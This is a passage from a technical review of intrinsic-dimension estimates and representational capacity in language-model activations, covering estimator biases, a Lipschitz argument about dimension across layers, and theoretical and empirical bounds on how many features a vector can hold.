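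Cheng and colleagues also used a measure called information imbalance to compare which extracts were neighbours at different layers. For each extract, the measure takes the nearest neighbour in layer A and ranks that neighbour by its distance from the extract in layer B. The average rank, scaled by the number of extracts, is near 0 if layer A predicts the neighbours in layer B and near 1 if it does not. Extracts that were neighbours at the peak were often far apart in the first layer. But the peak layers of different models predicted one another's neighbours well. By the peak, the models seem to have replaced much of the surface information about a text with a more abstract description that is similar across models.

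All of this evidence is correlational. The peak in intrinsic dimension coincides with the point where grammatical and semantic information becomes easy to extract, but this does not show that the model needs a high intrinsic dimension to process language. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing whether it does by removing layers or limiting their dimension.

The link between the peak and the model's decisions also varies by task. To find the layer where a correct answer first appears, Joshi and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to the activations at each layer, a step the model normally performs only after the last layer. On science and mathematics questions, accuracy rose most sharply just after the ID of the MLP outputs peaked. On a test of cause and effect, accuracy rose as the ID fell. In the residual stream, the ID changed more gradually. On simple arithmetic, accuracy in the larger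 Pythia models began to rise after the ID reached a low point instead of a peak. Joshi and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

### Surprisal

A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so higher average surprisal means the model predicted the text less well. Cheng and colleagues compared average surprisal with ID across 15 pairings of a model with a text collection. Lower surprisal was weakly correlated with a higher ID peak (−0.46, p = 0.09) and more strongly with an earlier one (0.65, p = 0.01). Since the 15 pairings involve only five models, neither result is secure.

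In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) found that texts with a higher ID had higher surprisal in all four models they tested, the opposite of the relationship Cheng and colleagues found. Viswanathan and colleagues estimated a separate ID for each of 2,244 texts from all 1,024 of its tokens, using GRIDE with the second and fourth neighbours. In OPT-6.7B, the correlation between ID and surprisal was 0.69 with TwoNN and 0.73 with larger neighbourhoods. Both findings can be true, because Cheng and colleagues compared different models, while this study compared different texts in the same model.

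Shuffling a text has the opposite effect within a single prompt, where it raises the ID peak. Viswanathan and colleagues reproduced both effects in the same model, Llama 3 8B, so the reversal comes from the choice of tokens to compare. The tokens of a coherent text share a subject, which limits how much their activations differ, and shuffling removes that limit. The last tokens of unrelated prompts share no subject, and shuffling probably removes some of the differences in meaning between the prompts. A high ID is therefore not a general sign of meaningful processing.

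Replacing only 10% of the words in a prompt with random ones raised the average within-prompt intrinsic dimension (ID) in Llama 3 8B. The increase usually levelled off once 40% to 60% of the words were random.

Viswanathan and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the correlation with surprisal. The scores for the next token are a linear function of the last layer's activation, and the ID of the scores closely tracks the ID of that layer (their logarithms have a correlation of 0.98). Scores that can vary in more ways may produce more uncertain predictions. If all possible sets of probabilities were equally likely, the expected entropy would grow roughly as the logarithm of the dimension, so doubling the dimension would add about 0.7. Real predictions are not distributed this simply, but in Llama 3 8B the ID of the scores and the entropy of the predictions had a correlation of 0.6.

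The same group used a linear classifier on the ID at each layer to detect malicious prompts before the model replied. It was right 90% to 94% of the time on three datasets of prompts with 500 to 1,000 tokens, compared with 53% to 80% for Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe text. However, the harmless examples in one dataset came from a general text collection, so the classifier may have learned to recognise a type of document instead of malicious intent. On another of the datasets, its accuracy was only 59% to 68% for prompts shorter than 500 tokens.

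### Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning

Few-shot prompting places worked examples before a question. Two groups compared how few-shot prompting and supervised fine-tuning affect the intrinsic dimension (ID) of activations at the last tokens of question prompts, and they reached opposite conclusions.

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) estimated the ID using GRIDE with k = 16 on 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In Llama 3 8B, the ID rose from 2.5 to a peak around layer 16, then fell sharply over the next three layers. The peak was 14 without examples, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. The way the activations clustered changed at about the same depth. With worked examples in the prompt, activations in the early layers formed 60 to 70 clusters that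 largely matched the questions' subjects. After the peak there were 10 to 20 clusters, and in fine-tuned models these corresponded more closely to the letter of the answer.

*A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2024) used TwoNN to estimate ID from 5,000 prompts in each of eight datasets. Averaged over layers, the ID of its four models was generally higher with few-shot prompting than after fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuned models were more accurate. This was also true of Llama 3 8B on MMLU, which Doimo and colleagues had also tested. The two groups used different neighbourhood sizes and fine-tuned their models differently, and either difference could explain why their results disagree. If such choices determine which ID is higher, the comparison is weak evidence about how fine-tuning changes a model.

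Janapati and Ji also varied the number of examples. The ID generally rose until there were about 5 to 10 examples, then levelled off or fell. In five of six experiments, it was highest where accuracy was at or near its maximum. Janapati and Ji suggest that further examples make the task clearer, so that activations for different questions become more alike. Joshi and colleagues looked only at the final layer's MLP output and found that its ID fell as they added examples.

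A low ID does not reliably indicate a capable model. Joshi and colleagues found that Llama models with a lower final-layer ID tended to be more accurate, but the correlation disappeared among models that beat a baseline. None of these studies manipulated ID, so they cannot show whether it affects accuracy.

### The steps of generated reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning produces a new activation at each layer for every token it generates. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, pooled these activations from 50 school mathematics problems, with at most 30 generated tokens per problem. They estimated the ID using the maximum-likelihood estimator with 20 neighbours. In Qwen3-8B, the ID fell in the middle layers, where most other studies found a peak, and four other models showed a similar pattern. The choice of points does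 not fully explain the difference, since Viswanathan and colleagues found a peak for tokens within one prompt.

In the same middle layers, Zhang and colleagues could more easily detect abstract patterns such as ABBA, regardless of which words filled them. A classifier trained on sequences like "cat dog dog cat" also recognised the pattern in "oil pig pig oil". Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell most when the researchers removed attention heads that combine information, which are concentrated in these layers. This is causal evidence that the heads matter, but the link between low ID and abstract reasoning remains a correlation.

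In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate intrinsic dimension (ID) for each generated answer, treating each token as a step along a path. They tested models from four families with up to 72 billion parameters and allowed answers of up to 15,000 tokens. The ID fell with depth and often ended below 10. Models with a lower ID did not consistently reason better, and some reasoned worse.

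Ma and colleagues nevertheless regard low intrinsic dimension (ID) as necessary for structured reasoning. But they found it in every model they tested, so they had no high-ID model for comparison. One of their controls shuffled the order of tokens within each path. If they only reordered the saved activations, the ID could not have changed, because it depends only on the distances between points.

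They also combined the ID with two other quantities in a score:

H = ln(D_world) · V / e^(0.1·D_stim)

Here D_stim is the ID of the generated answers and D_world is the ID of the model's embedding table. V, the information volume, measures how far the steps of an answer spread out. Models ranked by this score fell in nearly the same order as on reasoning benchmarks, with correlations above 0.9. However, the formula for V includes the model's ambient dimension, which tends to be greater in larger models. Larger models also tend to do better on benchmarks, so model size may account for part of the agreement. Ma and colleagues describe the score as correlational.

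## Why nearest-neighbour estimates can mislead

The intrinsic dimension (ID) estimates of about 20 assume that an activation's nearest neighbours are close enough for the data around it to look flat and evenly filled. In a sample of a few thousand activations, each with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, the neighbours may be too far away for that. The estimates also rise in layers where, according to a recent theorem, the true dimension cannot rise, and they change with the number of different words in the sample.

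### Too few points for the dimension

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested two estimators, TwoNN and maximum likelihood, on data of known dimension. They used balls of increasing dimension and drew 20 samples of 5,000 uniformly distributed points from each. Both estimates fell below the true dimension, and the gap widened rapidly as the dimension increased. Changing the number of neighbours did not close the gap. They also placed a 50-dimensional ball in spaces with more and more coordinates. The estimates stayed too low but hardly changed, so the unused coordinates do not cause the error.

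Nearest-neighbour estimates can mislead because the points are too sparse in high dimensions. If a D-dimensional ball of radius 1 contains N points, the one nearest the centre is typically about N^(−1/D) away from it. With 5,000 points, that distance is 0.014 in two dimensions, 0.65 in 20 and 0.92 in 100. A distance of 0.1 requires about 100 points in two dimensions, but 10^20 in 20.

Most points in a high-dimensional ball are also close to its surface. In 20 dimensions, the region within half a radius of the centre contains only about a millionth of the volume. A sphere centred on a typical point and large enough to reach its neighbours therefore extends well outside the ball, where there are no data. As the sphere's radius r grows, it takes in more empty space, so the number of points inside grows more slowly than r^D and the estimate of the dimension D is too low.

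By a rough calculation, TwoNN would give a dimension of only about 210 for 5,000 random points in a 1,000-dimensional ball. Two random points in the ball are almost always about 1.41 radii apart, and the nearest of the 5,000 is still about 1.33 radii away. The farthest is about 12% farther away than the nearest, whereas it would be only 0.9% farther if the number of points within distance r grew as r^1000 from there. At the distance of the nearest neighbours, that number grows roughly as r^210, which gives the estimate of 210. A thousand times as many points would raise the estimate only to about 280.

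More data does help eventually. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, prove that an estimator based on ratios of neighbour distances converges to the true dimension for a wide class of smooth surfaces and distributions, but they note that convergence is slower in higher dimensions. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, give figures for a related method, which uses the length of the shortest network connecting all the points. These are its average estimates for cubes:

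| True dimension | Estimate from 625 points | Estimate from 5,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| 17 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| 24 | 18.0 | 18.7 |
| 70 | 40.3 | 41.6 |

If activations resembled these cubes, an estimate of 20 would correspond to a true dimension of about 26, a moderate error. But nobody knows what shape the activations have. The estimates are not reliable lower bounds either, though researchers often call them that. Binnie and colleagues found that overestimates were common for points sampled from sets of rotations, and noise at short distances also pushes estimates up.

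Calibration can correct some of the bias. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) refines a method that simulates a sample of the same size in each candidate dimension and chooses the dimension whose sample best matches the data. The method compares the distances to neighbours and the angles between the directions to them. On 24 benchmark shapes, the original method's average error was 6.3%, compared with 11.1% for TwoNN and 18.8% for maximum likelihood.

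The correction is much less certain for neural networks. In four image-recognition networks, at the layers where the estimates peaked, one version of the calibration gave 17 to 37 dimensions and another gave 115 to 248. The lower figures come from requiring the average angle between neighbours to match the simulated data, and that angle depends on how much the vectors vary in length. In simulated 70-dimensional data with vectors of unequal length, a version with this requirement gave about 23 dimensions, but it gave about 72 after Huang and colleagues divided each vector by its length. Activations in language models also vary in length, so a calibrated estimate for them would depend on how researchers handled that variation.

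### Why the true dimension cannot rise

An estimator that is always too low could still show correctly which layers have a higher dimension. Schulte and Rügamer argue that nearest-neighbour estimates fail at this too. Their argument uses a precise definition of dimension. Let μ(B(x, r)) be the probability that a random activation lies within a distance r of the point x. The pointwise dimension at x is the limit

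d(x) = lim ln μ(B(x, r)) / ln r, as r → 0

If the probability shrinks as r^D, this limit is D. TwoNN, GRIDE and the maximum-likelihood estimator all aim at this quantity.

A function f is Lipschitz if it never increases the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor L:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

The theorem states that a Lipschitz function cannot raise the pointwise dimension. To prove it, take a small ball of radius ρ around x. The function sends every point in this ball to within Lρ of f(x). The ball of radius Lρ around f(x) therefore has at least as much probability as the original ball. If ν is the distribution of the points after the function has moved them, then

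ν(B(f(x), Lρ)) ≥ μ(B(x, ρ))

Now take logarithms and divide by ln(Lρ). This is negative when ρ is small, so the inequality reverses:

ln ν(B(f(x), Lρ)) / ln(Lρ) ≤ ln μ(B(x, ρ)) / (ln ρ + ln L)

As ρ goes to zero, ln ρ goes to minus infinity, so the constant ln L no longer matters. The left side approaches the dimension after applying the function, and the right side approaches the dimension before applying it.

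Nearly all the parts of a neural network are Lipschitz, including linear layers, the usual nonlinear functions, normalisation and the additions to the residual stream. Attention is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded. A chain of Lipschitz functions is also Lipschitz, so the dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. This also holds for data on several separate surfaces with different dimensions.

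Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 prompts from WikiText through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and found that the estimated intrinsic dimension of the last-token activations rose in the early layers of all three. The estimates also rose in image networks, even for images of a single category. A constant bias would not make the estimate rise while the true dimension falls, so they conclude that the estimates do not track even relative changes in the true dimension.

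The dimension at a point can be defined as the limit of ln p / ln r as r goes to zero, where p is the probability that an activation lies within distance r of that point. By this definition, the true dimension of every layer of every language model is zero. A vocabulary is finite and so is the length of every prompt, so one could number all possible prompts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and likewise the activations they produce. Suppose one of these activations occurs with probability c > 0. Every ball around it then has probability at least c, however small its radius r, so ln p / ln r goes to zero as r does.

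### What changes from layer to layer

If the estimates do not follow the true dimension, something else must produce the similar pattern across models. Schulte and Rügamer examined the distances used to calculate the estimates. In early layers, an activation's near and far neighbours move away from it by similar amounts, so the ratios between their distances approach 1 and the estimate rises. In later layers, the far neighbours move away slightly faster, and the estimate falls a little.

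The number of coordinates cannot explain this, because every layer of all three models has 4,096. The angles between activations do not explain it either, since the average cosine similarity hardly changes with depth. The activations do become longer with depth, in step with the distances between them. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the models move the last tokens of different prompts into separate regions as they add context.

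Expansion alone does not explain a higher estimate because, as Ong and colleagues emphasise, multiplying every distance by the same factor leaves the ratios unchanged. Suppose an activation's two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 11. This ratio alone gives an estimate of 1/ln(11/10), or about 10.5. If both distances double, to 20 and 22, the estimate stays the same. If both increase by 10, to 20 and 21, it rises to about 20.5. To raise the estimate, the expansion must therefore add a similar amount to short and long distances. This would happen if each layer added information that varied independently from prompt to prompt, and the higher estimate would then reflect a real change in the activations.

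Schulte and Rügamer also found that the entropy of the variances, which is the logarithm of the effective rank computed from them, rises and falls across layers much as the ID estimates do. They suggest that the ID estimates reflect how evenly the activations spread over linear directions. Their evidence is that the two curves have similar shapes, but the two measures can still differ greatly in size, as in the earlier example with 10,000 scattered features.

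### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies to the whole state of a network, but the estimates for language models usually use only the last token's activation. This activation depends on earlier positions as well as its own value in the layer below, because attention adds information from them. Suppose that a prompt has ten tokens, and that each token's vector can vary continuously in one way, independently of the others. The last token's activation starts with one dimension. After attention has combined the ten vectors, it can have ten, although the dimension of all the positions together has not risen above ten. An increase at the last token is therefore compatible with the theorem. This does not explain the increases in the convolutional image networks, where the estimates use the whole layer.

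The theorem also concerns the limit as the radius goes to zero, but an estimate uses neighbours at a finite distance, where ln L can matter. If L is 10 and ρ is 0.001, then ln ρ is −6.9 and ln ρ + ln L is −4.6. The right side of the inequality is then 1.5 times as large as it would be without ln L, so the theorem's argument allows the dimension at that scale to rise by up to half.

For example, a straight line folded back and forth across a square with sides of length 1, with neighbouring strands 0.001 apart, forms a curve about 1,000 units long. The function that folds the line is Lipschitz, and the dimension is 1 both before and after. If 10,000 points are picked at random along the curve, consecutive points are on average 0.1 apart along it, but a point's nearest neighbour in the square is only about 0.005 away, usually on another strand. TwoNN will therefore estimate a dimension of about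 2. An estimate of 1 would require well over a million points, enough for a point's closest neighbours to be on its own strand.

Both answers are correct at their own scale. For many purposes 2 is more useful, because it describes how the points fill the square. Schulte and Rügamer propose that a reliable estimator's estimates should at least never rise from layer to layer, but an estimator that accurately described the folded line at the scale of the sample would fail that test.

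The result that language models have dimension zero has a similar limitation. It holds for any system with discrete inputs, however rich its representations, so it doesn't show how a model arranges its activations. Binnie and colleagues make the related point that one can draw a curve through all the points in any finite dataset, so the dataset itself has no definite dimension. The distribution that generated the data does have one, but estimating it requires assumptions about which points count as close together.

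One can therefore defend the estimates as descriptions of shape at a particular scale. Cheng and colleagues found that the middle-layer peak in the estimated dimension of last-token activations is missing in an untrained model and on shuffled text, so it reflects something about how trained models process language. Huang and colleagues found that the rise and fall across layers in the image networks they studied also remained after one form of calibration. However, these results do not support the stronger claim that a model's state has about 20 independent variables, and a fall in the estimate from 20 to 10 between two layers does not show that half of them have disappeared.

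### The number of different words in the sample

The scale of a neighbourhood also determines which kinds of activations it contains. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, first compared Qwen3-8B's activations at nouns and prepositions, using 10,000 samples of each. Nouns had a higher ID in nearly every layer. This does not necessarily mean that nouns have more varied meanings, because the noun samples contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition samples only about 43. With 25 words of each kind and 400 samples per word, prepositions had the higher ID.

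To find out why, they built eleven sets of 10,000 samples that differed only in the number of distinct nouns, from one noun repeated 10,000 times to 10,000 nouns used once each. Each sample was a Wikipedia passage that ended at the chosen noun, with three complete sentences before the one containing it. The passages differed even when the noun was the same. They tested eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using GRIDE with neighbourhoods of 16 to 512 points.

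Adding nouns lowered the intrinsic dimension when there were few of them and raised it when there were many, though the increase eventually levelled off. The change between these patterns depended on the neighbourhood size.

Osman and colleagues derive the point of change by counting. Let N be the number of samples and n the number of different words, with the same number of samples, m = N/n, for each word. Assume that activations for the same word are closer to one another than to activations for other words. Each activation then has m − 1 neighbours that share its word, and all of these come before any others. Let k be the farther of the two neighbours that GRIDE compares (the previous section used k for the nearer one). The kth neighbour must belong to a different word as soon as k is greater than m − 1, which for whole numbers means k ≥ m. The change therefore begins at k = N/n, or

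n = N/k

For N = 10,000 and k = 128, this gives 10,000/128, or about 78 words. The nearer neighbour is number 64, and it must belong to a different word once n reaches about 156. Between 78 and 156 words, GRIDE compares a distance within one word's cluster with a distance to another cluster. The same counting gives the minimum share of the k neighbours that have a different word, which is 1 − (m − 1)/k, or zero if this is negative:

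| Different nouns | Samples per noun | Can neighbour 64 share the noun? | Can neighbour 128 share it? | Minimum share of neighbours with a different noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | Yes | Yes | 0% |
| 50 | 200 | Yes | Yes | 0% |
| 100 | 100 | Yes | No | 23% |
| 250 | 40 | No | No | 70% |
| 2,500 | 4 | No | No | 98% |

The formula, which has no adjustable parameters, predicted where the change began in all eight models. When the group plotted ID against k/m, the curves for all six neighbourhood sizes nearly coincided, with the change starting at k/m = 1 and ending at k/m = 2. The result also held for the maximum-likelihood estimator and for a mixture of nouns, verbs and other kinds of words.

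The ID describes how one word's activation varies with context below the transition, and how the activations of different words are arranged above it. The original comparison mixed these two properties. The prepositions averaged more than 230 samples per word, so most of their neighbourhoods at k = 128 could stay within one word. The nouns averaged fewer than four, so nearly all of their neighbourhoods had to include other nouns.

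Osman and colleagues suggest that, below the transition, the intrinsic dimension is higher with fewer nouns because more samples of each noun reveal more of the ways context can change its representation. Bias from sparse sampling would have the same effect, since 10,000 samples fill out a word's cluster better than 200.

The middle-layer peak appeared on both sides of the transition, which supports the view that it is a real feature of how models arrange their activations. Sets of samples close to the transition also had a second, sharper peak in the late layers, but the group attributes it to the change in neighbours. In early and middle layers, nearly all of an activation's closest neighbours shared its word, as the derivation assumes. By the final layers, only 20% to 40% did in the most varied sets. A neighbourhood that began within one word could therefore spread to others in later layers.

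Estimates from natural text are harder to interpret because some words are much more common than others. If 5% of 10,000 samples end in "the", each of those 500 activations can have 128 nearest neighbours that also come from "the", while nearly all of a rare word's neighbours must come from other words. The ID estimate averages over both cases. This can happen even with TwoNN, which uses only two neighbours, because a word needs to occur only three times for both of an activation's neighbours to come from the same word. Mabrok's estimates of about 20 used every token in a set of Wikipedia passages, so they may partly reflect how common words vary with context.

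### Comparing two estimates

Two ID estimates are comparable only if they use the same estimator, the same number of activations and the same neighbourhood size k. Suppose the activations come from 100 different words and k = 128. A sample of 10,000 activations has 100 per word, so each neighbourhood must include activations from other words. A sample of 20,000 has 200 per word, so a neighbourhood can stay within one word. The two estimates could differ entirely because of sample size, even with k fixed.

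The texts also need the same number of different words at the measured positions, with the same number of samples for each word. This may not be enough, because other properties can make activations cluster. For example, Osman and colleagues say that specialised technical text may form a tighter cluster than general text even after the words are matched. The choice of positions also determines whether shuffling the words raises or lowers the ID.

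Researchers should treat activation lengths the same way on both sides of a comparison, because scaling each activation to the same length, for example, can change which ones are neighbours. They also need to remove exact duplicates, as Huang and colleagues did, because a nearest neighbour at distance zero makes the ratio undefined. Duplicates are especially likely at the embedding, where every occurrence of a token has the same vector.

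Researchers can estimate the sparse-sampling bias by simulating data with the same number of points and a known dimension, and they can see how much the estimate varies by chance by repeating the measurement on separate samples. They should also report the estimate for several neighbourhood sizes, along with the proportion of neighbours that share a word. They should report this proportion even when comparing two layers of one model on the same text, because it can fall sharply in the late layers.

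## How much a vector of fixed width can hold, in theory

The mathematical limits on how much a single activation can hold depend on what counts as holding something. The spread of a model's activations does not show these limits. A vector of 4,096 numbers contains enough information to specify thousands of words, but far fewer features can be active at once if a layer has to read each one out with a weighted sum.

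### Room for nearly orthogonal directions

Superposition needs directions that are almost at right angles, and a space of d dimensions has vastly more than d of them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, include a short proof that uses random vectors. Toss a coin to set each of a vector's d coordinates to +1/√d or −1/√d, which gives the vector a length of 1. The overlap of two such vectors, meaning their dot product, is then an average of d random signs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, limits how often it is large:

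P(|overlap| ≥ μ) ≤ 2e^(−dμ²/2)

A set of m vectors has about m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair overlaps by μ or more is at most m²e^(−dμ²/2). If this is less than 1, a set with no such pair must exist. That is the case whenever

m < e^(dμ²/4)

In 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees 28,000 directions with no overlap above 0.1, which means the angle between any two is within 6° of a right angle. Allowing overlaps of up to 0.15 raises the number to about 10 billion.

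The tighter limit is on how many features are active at once. Suppose a layer reads feature i by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction aᵢ. If zⱼ is the strength of feature j, the reading is

ẑᵢ = zᵢ + Σ zⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩

where the sum runs over the other features. This sum is the interference, and inactive features add nothing to it, however many there are. With k active features of strength at most 1 and overlaps of at most μ, the error can reach about kμ. A model could therefore have millions of features available and still misread them when a few dozen are active.

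### Linear and non-linear decoding

A more elaborate decoder can remove some of this interference. Take the earlier example of five features arranged as a pentagon in a plane, and suppose that only the first is active, at strength 1. Dot products with the five directions give 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81, so four absent features seem to be present. A non-linear decoder can instead compare the combinations of features that would produce the vector and choose the one with the smallest total strength. The first feature's two neighbours could also produce the vector, but each would need a strength of 1.62, for a total of 3.24, so the decoder correctly chooses the first feature alone at strength 1.

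This is the method of compressed sensing, a field of mathematics that grew out of work in 2006 by Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho. They showed that a suitable arrangement of m feature directions allows exact recovery of any k active features if d is of order

k log(m/k)

The formula resembles the number of bits needed to specify which k of the m features are active. The number of dimensions required grows only slightly faster than the number of active features.

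Garg and colleagues asked what happens when decoding has to be linear. In their setting, each feature has a representation vector, which the model adds to the activation in proportion to the feature's strength, and a probe vector, whose dot product with the activation gives the reading. Every reading must be within ε of the true strength, whichever k features are active and whatever their strengths between −1 and 1. They prove that a width of order

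k² log m

is enough, and that the width must be at least of order

(k²/log k) log(m/k)

In both cases the constant factor depends on ε. The second result also requires ε to be greater than √5·k^(3/2)/√m.

The square comes from the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign and adds up. To keep the total below ε, each overlap must be below ε/k. Since the width needed for overlaps of size μ grows as 1/μ², reducing the overlap k-fold requires k² times as many dimensions.

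That argument shows that one arrangement needs many dimensions, but a cleverer one might need fewer. To rule this out, Garg and colleagues consider an m × m table of how strongly each feature's probe responds to each feature. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. The table's rank is at most d, because the probes and representation vectors have only d coordinates. A 2003 theorem by Noga Alon implies that a table with large diagonal entries and very small entries elsewhere has a high rank. If d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features must therefore include two that interfere by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks, then shows that there are enough interfering pairs for one probe to respond this strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign. When those k features are active together, that probe's reading is wrong by more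 than ε.

To see how the formulas scale, set d = 4,096 and m = 100,000, use natural logarithms and set every constant to one:

| Type of decoding | Formula set equal to 4,096 | Active features, k |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear | k ln(m/k) | about 860 |
| Linear, sufficient width | k² ln m | about 19 |
| Linear, necessary width | (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) | about 45 |

These figures show how the bounds scale and are not predictions for any model. The real constants are unknown or depend on the error allowed, and switching to base-2 logarithms alone lowers the first figure from 860 to about 545. With ε = 0.5 and 100,000 features, the lower bound applies only when k is 17 or less, so it does not strictly apply at k = 45. Neither 19 nor 45 supports the measured count of about 25 active concept vectors in Claude models.

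Doubling the width to 8,192 raises the second figure only from 19 to 27, while the non-linear figure more than doubles, to about 2,100. Having a hundred times as many available features would lower the second figure only from 19 to 16.

Requiring every combination of features to work is also very demanding. With the constants from the coin-tossing proof, 4,096 dimensions guarantee errors below 0.5 for every combination of only 4 active features out of 100,000. If the active features are chosen at random, their interference mostly cancels. The same inequality gives a 99% chance that all 100,000 readings are within 0.5 when 30 features are active, and the number of features that can be active grows in proportion to d. A model that can tolerate occasional errors may therefore not need a width that grows with the square of the number of active features, unless the features that tend to occur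 together also interfere in the same direction.

Linear decoding matters because everything a layer does starts with it. After normalisation, attention computes its queries, keys and values as weighted sums of the activation's coordinates, and each MLP neuron computes such a sum before adding a bias and applying a nonlinear function. Garg and colleagues prove that the bias and nonlinear function don't improve the scaling, even if a neuron only has to detect whether a feature is on or off. They leave open whether several layers together could decode more efficiently. They also note that a layer can take only as many readings as it has neurons, so it cannot read every feature in a huge dictionary separately.

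### Estimates for real models

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimated how many nearly orthogonal directions real models have room for. The first step was to choose how much overlap a model tolerates. Guha measured the cosine similarity between every two token embeddings and took the mean plus two standard deviations as the tolerance. The second step was to find out how many directions fit within a given tolerance. Guha used an optimiser to push up to 32,000 vectors as far apart as possible in spaces of 32 to 4,096 dimensions, then fitted a formula to the results. A simple version is

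number of directions ≈ d·e^(dε²/1.293)

where ε is now the largest overlap between any two directions. The estimates for individual models come from a version with four fitted constants:

| Model | Width, d | Tolerance | Estimated directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 460,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 6.4 million |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 40 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 44 million |
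| DeepSeek R1 | 7,168 | 0.059 | 1.2 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 120 billion |

Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 7B have the same width, but their estimates differ by a factor of six because their tolerances differ by 0.009. At a width of 8,192, raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.09 would increase the estimate from 240 million to 200 trillion. Guha considers the absolute values unreliable for this reason and recommends using the estimates only to compare models. The method gave no meaningful answer for a second group of models, including GPT OSS 20B, because their embeddings were too similar to one another.

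The formula describes sets in which no pair's similarity exceeds the tolerance, but some pairs of the embeddings do exceed it. If their similarities followed a normal distribution, about 2% of pairs would be above the mean plus two standard deviations. The estimates also assume that features can overlap as much as token embeddings do, and they extrapolate from 32,000 vectors to millions or billions.

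Features also do not strictly need nearly orthogonal directions. Garg and colleagues construct an example in which all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction, yet linear probes still separate them. This works as long as each probe is nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors. However, such arrangements require longer vectors and are impossible if every vector must have a length close to 1.

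Even if millions of directions were available, their number would not determine working capacity. With a tolerance of 0.055, nine other active features could shift a reading by about 0.5 if all their overlaps were at the maximum and had the same sign.

### A thousand tokens in one vector

An activation vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. It takes at most about 17 bits to specify one token from the model's vocabulary of 128,256, so one vector could in principle specify about 3,860 tokens.

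Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how close a model can get to this ceiling. They placed one new vector in front of each text, left the model's weights unchanged, and adjusted the vector by gradient descent until the model predicted each token of the text. With one such vector, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,568-token passages from books with over 99% accuracy. It did equally well on fan fiction published after its training, so it was not just reproducing memorised books. For random sequences of words, the limit was 792 tokens.

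The two limits differ because the model can predict much of an ordinary text without the vector. The vector reduced the total surprisal of a text by about 4,900 bits for books, 4,800 for fan fiction and 4,500 for random words. Its capacity in bits is therefore roughly constant, at about 7% of the theoretical maximum of 65,536. Other models had much lower limits, at 512 tokens of book text for Llama-3.2-1B and 80 for Pythia-160M. With sixteen vectors, Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce 7,168 tokens.

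A model that can reproduce 1,568 tokens from one vector cannot necessarily use 1,568 pieces of information at once. Kuratov and colleagues found each vector by a long search, whereas a model has to produce its own activations in a single forward pass. Networks trained to do the compression usually fit no more than about 10 tokens in a vector without loss. The model also reproduced the text one token at a time, with a separate forward pass for each token and access to the correct preceding text. The researchers did not test whether it could answer a question that required several parts of the stored text at once.

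### Different prompts, different activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same final-layer activation at their last token. In this sense, the last activation identifies the whole prompt, which seems to imply an even larger capacity.

The proof has three steps. First, the squared distance between the activations of two prompts is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, much as a curve has no area. Second, for any two prompts, at least one choice of weights gives them different activations, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of giving two prompts the same activations.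 Third, a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it to zero volume, so the result still holds after any finite number of training steps. The proof assumes smooth components, a finite vocabulary and context, and step sizes between 0 and 1.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six models, comparing about five billion pairs of prompts, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two activations were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models when activations were rounded to 8 bits, but some at 4 bits. The separation between the pairs of prompts that were hardest to tell apart shrank as the context grew.

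The theorem concerns exact real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. With 16-bit numbers, a vector of width 4,096 has 2^65,536 possible values. There are more 4,000-token prompts than that, so some of them must share an activation, even if nobody ever finds a pair.

Identifying a prompt is also much easier than using it. The theorem applies to an untrained model with random weights, which can do nothing useful with its input. Activations for different prompts have to differ, but the difference may be tiny and in a form that no later layer can use.

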